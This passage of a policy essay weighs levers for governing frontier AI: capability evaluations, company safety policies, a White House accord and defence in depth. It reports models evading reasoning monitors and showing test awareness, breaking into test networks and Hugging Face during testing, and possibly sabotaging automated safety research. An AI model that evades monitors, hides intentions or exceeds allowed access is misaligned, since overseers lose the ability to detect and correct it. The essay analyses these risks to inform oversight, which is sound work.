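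That method depends on models revealing their intentions in their reasoning, and newer models may be less open. OpenAI published a system card, or safety report, for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The signs of test awareness make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. They don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra was hiding anything, because a model that recognises a test may still behave as it would anywhere else.

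Outside testers also have less time. In July 2026, some said that companies now gave them days with a model before release instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit, so they can't run large evaluations. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios.

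Hard tests have become expensive too. EquiStamp, a testing company, received a request for a hacking test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. A test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, and it would lose its value once software makers fixed the flaws.

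METR has a similar problem, because it has to pay skilled people to do a task before it knows how long the task takes. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. *Time Horizon 1.1* had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, but METR had timed people on only five and estimated the length of the rest. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also from METR, says that limited capacity forces METR to measure some models late and skip others.

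The margin of error is widest for the most capable models because there are so few long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, going from 12 hours to 66 would take almost nine months, longer than the gap between early sign and danger in the example above.

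Forecasting is difficult as well. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, expected the best model to reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March considered that much too low. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put public models at up to 27 hours, close to the January forecast. But METR had introduced new and harder tasks by then, so the comparison doesn't show whether the forecast was right.

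The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. Testers therefore have a fair idea of how fast models are approaching a dangerous level of capability, but a much poorer idea of how far they are from it.

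METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement and can't be checked automatically. It asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. If AI can help to build models but not to design good tests of them, human testers will fall further behind developers.

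### A warning that arrived in time?

Evaluations have proved most useful for measuring AI models' hacking ability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model finished in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

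AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier networks, Zero Energy contained no weak path for models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results for three OpenAI models.

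| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour before in its test networks. Some conditions favoured the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The result therefore shows how much ability the safeguards have to contain, rather than what a member of the public could do with the released model.

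A FLOP count might have shown that a training run was unusually large, but not that the resulting model could break into a well-defended network for $168. This warning was also specific enough to act on. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours.

The same case shows that a danger can follow soon after an early sign. About seven months passed between AISI's report on Claude Mythos Preview and its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. There was no early sign on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and its successor succeeded every time. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

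Other tests showed a more gradual change between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, found that the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. Part of the difference between tests may be that a long attack succeeds only if every step does. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete a 32-step attack in only 3% of attempts, assuming the steps are independent and it can't retry. At 99% per step, it would succeed in 72%. Tests that count completed steps, as The Last Ones did, should therefore give earlier warning than tests that count only complete attacks.

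Tests also become outdated, as compute thresholds do. If hacking ability doubles every 3.6 months, it grows 2.6-fold in the five months it takes to build a network like Zero Energy. If designers aim just beyond today's best model, the next model will pass the test as soon as it is finished.

A warning about the newest model doesn't stop criminals from using the weaker ones they already have. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen AI-assisted attacks rise markedly since September. The attackers mostly combine hacking software with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones, and none of the weaknesses they exploit are new, so holding back GPT-6.2 Astra would not have stopped them.

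Open models may also catch up quickly. In 2025 they trailed the frontier in hacking ability by six to ten months. AISI later found a shorter lag, but that finding is based on models from before the jump that began with Claude Mythos Preview, and AISI does not assume it holds for the newest abilities. If it does, defenders have less than the earlier six to ten months between a warning about a closed model and the release of an open model with the same abilities.

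### Access, time and the power to act

Testers can't secure the access they need by themselves. Barnett and Thiergart want outside auditors to have the same access as the developer, including to versions of its models without safety training. METR's assessment of Anthropic came closer to this than most, since METR saw internal data. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, though outsiders can't check them. A law could require companies to show such evidence to a regulator in confidence, which would protect trade secrets without making the public rely on one nonprofit's word.

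Testers also need access before a model is finished. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or the company's own tests, so testing just before release comes too late. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing, which supports his argument. Testers can cause such incidents too. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* describes AISI's disclosure that its own AI research system had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people". Evaluating dangerous models therefore depends on secure facilities and on technical research into controlling the models during tests.

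Evaluators could get more time from longer test periods or slower AI progress. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days, from 10 to 13 November. That was enough because the model succeeded, but if it had failed, four days would have been a weak basis for calling it safe. Compute limits could slow progress. In the earlier example, a limit that lengthened the doubling time from 3.6 months back to seven would extend the gap between early sign and danger from about seven months to 14. A compute limit that has too many gaps to prevent a dangerous model could still be worth having for the extra time.

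Finally, a test result has no effect unless someone acts on it. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level of hacking ability, and it strengthened the model's safeguards. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical at its launch in mid-November, about two weeks before AISI published its results. OpenAI responded to the evidence in both cases, but it also decided for itself what response was sufficient.

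Barnett and Thiergart warn that a company in this position will face pressure to find a quick, incomplete fix or to dismiss the test as too immature to justify a delay. They propose setting cautious limits in advance, letting trusted outsiders verify compliance, and halting development after a breach until the developer can make a principled case that continuing is safe. Enforcing such a halt requires either a regulator with legal authority or company rules that bind the people who want to release the model.

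## Could companies' own rules and safety research carry it?

The leading AI companies already have rules for what to do when a test shows that a model is dangerous. A strategy could rely mainly on those rules, since the companies see their models first and can act fastest. It could also rely on the companies' researchers to make models so safe that nobody needs to restrain them.

### How a frontier safety policy works

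In a frontier safety policy, a company names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards it promises to apply to a model with those abilities. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months.

Anthropic (2026) describes its original policy as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon, Anthropic would filter dangerous requests and answers, and protect the model's weights more closely against theft. The company grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, each stricter than the last. It defined in detail the levels it expected to need soon and left the later ones largely undefined. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic also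 promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic introduced the stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, and says the need to comply with its own rules pushed it to develop better filters. This is the company's own judgement, but it is plausible, because managers have a reason to give the people building a filter what they need if a model can't launch without one. A regulator would have struggled to specify such filters in 2023, when developers were still working out how to build them.

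### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this system with the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone.

One of Anthropic's reasons is that dangerous thresholds proved hard to recognise. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time the trial ended.

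Anthropic also doubts that any company could provide the later safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND has described a level of security meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers. It calls that level "currently not possible" and expects reaching it will require help from national security agencies.

The company's main argument is that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported.

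Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders regard Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause as a broken commitment. Some conclude that no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. Their objection is strong because competition was already foreseeable when Anthropic made the promise in 2023. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had to act on it.

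Economic theory partly supports Anthropic. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. If one slows down, the others slow only part of the way, so the risk falls, but by much less than it would under a rule that binds all three. The modeled laboratories all devote the same share of compute to safety, so the model can't show whether a pause would hand the lead to less careful companies, as Anthropic claims.

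Under the February policy, Anthropic still promised to delay in two cases. If it had a clear lead in building a model that could dramatically accelerate research, it would wait until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained. It would also wait if all its competitors with such models had strong safety measures and it had not yet matched them. It made no promise to delay if the race was close and at least one competitor lacked strong safety measures, which is when a race is most dangerous.

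### Anthropic reaches a threshold

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, because faster research could bring all the other dangerous abilities sooner. In February, the company said it would treat the threshold as met once a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. The policy has since been revised several times, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the July version is based on the company's overall rate of progress. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause.

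In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a survey of how staff used the models, and METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about risk.

In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version of the report. The private version put the central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

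In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

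On the same day, METR published its own estimate that progress had roughly doubled. Its team had spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the acceleration ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4-fold when METR included other laboratories' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

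The range is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A company that has promised to act at 2 can therefore defend either figure, and it has a commercial reason to choose the lower one.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speedup in researchers' work. If training compute and better methods had contributed equally to capability, and compute kept growing at the same rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra allows for two to three times. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the improvement, or four to nine times. Each discovery also makes the next one harder, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times.

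Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which is close. But METR's criticism of the February survey applies here too, because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their own work. The calculation also fails if methods now depend more on computing power than on labour, or if progress on tasks with checkable answers overstates progress in general.

On 9 November, Anthropic said it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that the company as a whole had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research. The second statement appeared in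 a filing for Anthropic's planned share sale, where the law penalises misleading investors, while no comparable penalty applies to its safety policy.

Under the February policy, meeting this threshold did not require a general pause. Anthropic promised ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and risk reports with outside review. By its own account, these promises fall short of what safety would require. It recommended a much higher standard for the industry as a whole, under which a developer should be able to argue strongly that even a leading state couldn't use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe, that the developer's own chief executive couldn't misuse the models, and that the models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves.

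On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web (2026) reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark.

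Anthropic's investor documents give the accusation some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads them as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan and as ruling out a slower pace unless the whole industry slows. That position is consistent if the company's rivals would build self-improving AI less carefully. Hundreds of signatures can't establish whether they would, and the company can't settle the question either, because it has a strong incentive to believe they would.

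### How independent are the Accord's four layers?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends self-regulation to most of the American frontier industry. President Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to set up four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

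| Layer | Task | Who chooses its members |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment, and stop them from entering computer systems in unintended ways | Company managers |
| Internal oversight team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | Company managers |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Apparently the company |
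| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and make sure that problems are fixed | Whoever controls the board |

The design resembles how large companies audit their accounts. Its most useful feature is that auditors report to directors, so a chief executive can't easily hide a bad finding. But American law gives financial audits more support. A listed company's independent directors must hire its auditor, a public body inspects the auditors' work, and executives can go to prison for knowingly certifying false accounts. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalty for a company that ignores the Accord, which Trump called morally binding. Companies also appear free to choose their evaluators and keep the findings secret.

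The board committee's independence will vary by company. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect directors. At Anthropic, a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees may not directly hold company stock elects a majority of the board. However, Fortune (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* that the seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost all other matters. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and considers it better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety.

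Outside reviewers can still be candid when a company chooses them. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and let it use their models for free. METR criticised Anthropic's risk reports twice in 2026. Anthropic's February policy barred reviewing organisations from having a financial interest in the company. The policy let reviewers publish criticism if they did not reveal trade secrets, but gave them no power to stop a model. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decided whether a risk assessment was adequate. The board and the trust had to approve it only if the company relied heavily on the argument that competitors' models were dangerous anyway.

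A company that dislikes its reviewers can also stop inviting them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena the full METR assessment, because Anthropic's redactions hid much of the evidence from legislators as well as competitors. Unlike any layer of the Accord, a subpoena would work even if the company objected.

Even perfect audits would not slow the race, because the Accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan's model starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe when three companies race. Raising the share of compute that every company devotes to safety from 5% to 25% would only lower that chance to about 54%, while a common limit on research would lower it to about 4%. Gan took the 75% figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and chose other values to fit that example, so these results are not an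 independent estimate of the danger. They illustrate why checking safety measures may achieve little when companies keep all the rewards of moving faster.

### When insiders disagree

The inner layers work only if employees can report what they find. On 9 October 2026, ten days after the Accord, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

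The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping secrets, some of which could help others build dangerous models. But an evaluator needs to hear from staff who know where a company's safety case is weak. If the company alone decides when such a conversation breaches confidentiality, cautious employees will say less, even if OpenAI decided fairly in this case.

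Anthropic's February policy promised anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and no contract terms that stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. These promises are useful, but the company would judge alleged violations itself. A law could name the regulators and evaluators staff may approach and let a court decide whether an employer had punished someone for doing so.

### Would solving alignment make outside rules unnecessary?

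Technical safety research could reduce the need for all this supervision. If researchers found a reliable way to stop models of any size from deceiving people, resisting shutdown or helping with serious crimes, governments would have less reason to limit compute or inspect laboratories. Companies might also adopt the method without a treaty, since they and their customers prefer models that follow instructions.

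Companies' own rules and safety research could be enough only if good behaviour taught in training carries over to situations the developers never anticipated. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained older Claude models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas. They reported that this cut the models' misbehaviour to about zero in a separate test, where the models faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Advising someone else is different from acting under temptation, so the models seem to have learned something more general than a set of approved answers.

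Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Models trained directly on cases like those in the test did better on that test but no better on separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test score might have concluded that the direct method worked.

Jack Lindsey (2026) was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for Anthropic's interpretability team in December. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

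The two accounts can be reconciled, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carries over and some does not, while Lindsey was describing what often happens across many attempts. The experiments support teaching models the reasons behind a rule as well as giving them examples of following it. But they used older models and mainly one test, so Lindsey's broader judgement is the better guide to how far companies can rely on current methods.

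A low failure rate in a test also provides less assurance than it seems to. If a model misbehaved in none of 1,000 independent test cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that made a million consequential decisions a day would fail about 3,000 times. Most failures would be harmless, but a company that let AI systems run its research would need to know that none was catastrophic. Other techniques, such as monitoring, might catch some of these failures if they don't share the same weakness.

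Even a reliable method wouldn't stop developers who ignored it or people who used an obedient model to seize power. Someone with a model's weights could also train the good behaviour away.

### Could AI do the safety research?

Human researchers may be too slow to solve alignment before AI becomes dangerous, so some companies hope to automate the work. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a new team that would build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human, then run it with vast amounts of compute to work out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had already secured and aimed to solve the problem within four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024 after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

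The idea is more realistic now than it was in 2023, because AI already does much of the companies' technical work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average between 2021 and 2025. Much safety research also consists of writing code and running experiments. If AI systems can do that work quickly and cheaply, a small safety team could try hundreds of ideas it otherwise wouldn't have time for.

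The main reply is that people would have to trust the research before they could trust the AI that produced it. A misaligned AI might sabotage its results, and an honest one might make mistakes that its supervisors couldn't spot. This is part of why MIRI rejects Plan A's use of expert-level AIs. Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, and says people should then consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

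Supporters can answer that checking a result is often easier than producing it. For example, researchers could train a model to have a hidden goal, then see whether an AI-designed detection method finds it. They could also give the same task to several AI systems and have people examine any disagreements. These checks make automation useful for well-defined problems. The most important question, though, is whether a method that works on today's models will work on a more capable one, and the checks are weaker there because researchers can't build in a kind of flaw they haven't imagined.

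Because of this difference, automation could increase the danger. AI systems improve fastest at tasks with checkable answers, which make up much of capabilities research. Designing evaluations is a form of safety research, and the models METR tested could not yet design a useful one.

Suppose that, without AI assistance, dangerous models were four years away and adequate safety methods were six. If AI doubled the speed of both kinds of research, the models would arrive in two years and the methods in three, a year too late. If AI doubled the speed of capabilities research but made safety research only 20% faster, the methods would arrive three years too late. In either case, safety research would have to go three times as fast as it would without AI for the methods to be ready in time.

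The pace of safety research could depend heavily on how much compute it gets. If it depends equally on labour and experiments, as Cotra assumes for capabilities research, ten times as much labour would make it only about 3.2 times as fast. Raising safety research's share of a company's compute from 5% to 25% would speed it up by a further factor of 2.2. But AI labour also makes each chip more productive in capabilities research, so a company gives up more progress in the race with each chip it moves to safety. A minimum share of compute for safety at every company, like the one the AI Futures Project proposes, would remove much of that disadvantage.

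### What insiders need from outside

Companies can deal quickly with dangers that no law has described. Managers can restrict a model's access to the internet the same afternoon an engineer reports a problem. An inspector could order the same restriction, but might arrive weeks later and need the engineer to explain the danger. Laws that replaced companies' judgement with a fixed list of safeguards would lose this advantage.

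A company is less likely to use that freedom when caution would lose it customers or its lead. Anthropic's revision in February is the clearest evidence, because the company explained that it could not promise to do alone what it wanted everyone to do. Rules that bind competitors would weaken that excuse and make promises easier to keep. Legal protection for staff and guaranteed access for evaluators would make it easier to check whether a company had kept its promises.

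Technical research can make a dangerous model safer, whereas a compute limit can only delay the model and an evaluation can only reveal the danger. But this research takes time, and a race between companies leaves less of it. In Gan's model, three racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months, which gives safety researchers more than four additional years. Gan assumes that a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%.

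The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. If researchers learned nothing during the delay, slowing down would only lengthen the time people lived with dangerous systems, and the total risk would rise. Governments that impose a delay therefore have a strong reason to fund safety research and make sure companies give it enough compute.

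## When do several safeguards reduce risk more than one?

Every lever examined so far can fail. Compute limits stop working within a few years, evaluations miss abilities, and companies withdraw promises that would make them lose their lead. A government might therefore use several levers and hope they don't all fail together. Engineers call this defence in depth, which means layering safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail.

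The best-known picture of the idea comes from James Reason, who studied accidents in complex organisations and compared their safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese standing in a row. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains that some of the holes are mistakes by front-line staff, such as a nurse misreading a label. Others are latent, left earlier by poor management or faulty design. An accident happens when holes in every slice line up.

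The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares AI safeguards to infection control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each leave gaps but together reduce the risk substantially. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) arranges AI safeguards in four layers: training that limits unwanted behaviour, filters in the finished product, monitoring after release, and societal resilience. Companies concentrate on the early layers, and *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that their policies implicitly assume prevention will succeed.

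The picture doesn't show how much protection another slice adds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose that any one of three safeguards could prevent a disaster, and that each fails 20% of the time. If they fail independently, meaning that one failing doesn't change the chance that the others fail, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

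Now suppose that a single event, with a 5% chance of happening, would defeat all three. This is a common-cause failure. Each safeguard still fails 20% of the time overall, so someone who inspected them one by one would notice no difference. Let q be the chance that a safeguard fails when the event doesn't happen:

0.05 + 0.95q = 0.20, so q = 0.15 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.158.

All three fail if the event happens, or if it doesn't happen and each fails for its own reasons:

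0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³ ≈ 0.05 + 0.004 = 0.054, or 5.4%.

That is almost seven times the risk with independent safeguards. Adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind lowers it only to about 5.1%.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the common cause | Chance the last one fails once the others have (common cause) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | – |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% | 37% |
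| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.1% | 94% |

The fourth safeguard adds so little because, if the other three have failed, there is a 93% chance that the event has happened, in which case the fourth fails too. The risk stays above 5% no matter how many of these safeguards a government adds.

A single safeguard improved to a 5% failure rate would do slightly better than three or four of the original ones. But this improvement is hard to achieve, because unless the safeguard also resists the event, it has to work perfectly the rest of the time.

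Two other improvements help more. Halving the chance of the event, with everything else unchanged, reduces the joint failure probability of the three safeguards to 2.9%. Adding a fourth safeguard that the event can't affect reduces the joint failure probability to 1.1% if the new safeguard fails 20% of the time, and to 2.7% if it fails half the time. An unreliable safeguard with different weaknesses can therefore reduce risk more than a reliable one that shares the existing weaknesses.

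Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, use a version of the calculation that allows for such links. They multiply the chance that a catastrophe begins, the chance that it becomes global if it begins, and the chance that it kills everyone if it becomes global. Halving any of the three halves the chance of extinction, but some are much easier to halve than others. People might deflect a large asteroid or store food in case one hits, but they could do little to keep the damage local after the impact.

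They also warn about "risk factors", conditions such as bad global governance that weaken several defences without being catastrophes themselves. Their smaller-scale example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two planes. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted extra planes to this one, which became too congested for planes to use separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

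### How often do separate checks fail together?

In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers at two universities independently wrote a program from the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared errors came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

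Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined programs in groups of three by majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and more than two-thirds of the possible groups never failed.

AI models that judge other models' work seem to share more of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whichever one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

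k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no panel of any size could exceed 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%.

In a similar test on legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong, so better models may not solve the problem.

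A majority vote is a poor way to combine safeguards, however, if one justified objection is enough to stop a release. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on the same 5.1% of items, while the best single judge was wrong on 28%. A panel in which any judge can stop a release could therefore miss far fewer dangers than its best member, though many more than nine independent judges would. It would also raise more false alarms. If three independent reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of harmless models, together they block 27%.

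These experiments on AI outputs are directly relevant to evaluations and monitoring, where AI systems increasingly check other AI systems. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that safeguards rely on partly independent observations, models and authority. Independent authority matters as much as independent technology. For example, managers choose the members of two of the Accord's four layers, so a manager determined to release a model could weaken both.

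### Levers in parallel and in series

A portfolio can combine measures in quite different ways. Blanken and Lepore's *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* separates true redundancy in military planning from expanded capacity, diversification and overlapping missions.

The calculations so far describe safeguards in parallel, where any one is enough to stop an attempt. If someone tries to make a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, the chatbot's filter may block the request, or a DNA company may refuse the order. The attempt succeeds only if both safeguards fail.

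When developers can substitute one input for another, limits on those inputs work in series, so all of them must hold. A developer who can't use more compute can look for better methods, so the draft treaty against large training runs limits both. If each limit independently has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that both hold is 81%. If developers had a third way to make progress, and the limit on it were equally reliable and independent, the chance that all three hold would be about 73%.

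The second limit is still worth having, because the compute cap would eventually fail without it. But both limits have to hold, so if each is 90% reliable and they fail independently, the pair is only 81% reliable.

When two limits must both hold, the weaker one usually deserves attention first. If one holds with 90% probability and the other with 60%, and they fail independently, both hold with 54% probability. Adding ten percentage points to the weaker limit raises this to 63%, while adding them to the stronger one raises it only to 60%. Common causes of failure make backup safeguards less useful, but they increase the chance that two limits both hold. If two limits that each hold 90% of the time always failed together, both would hold 90% of the time, compared with 81% if they failed independently.

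Enforcement depends on evaluation because regulators can stop only the dangerous models that testers find. If testers find 80% of dangerous models and regulators stop 70% of those, together they stop 56% of all dangerous models. Perfect tests would raise this only to 70%.

| Pair of measures | Harm to prevent | How they combine |
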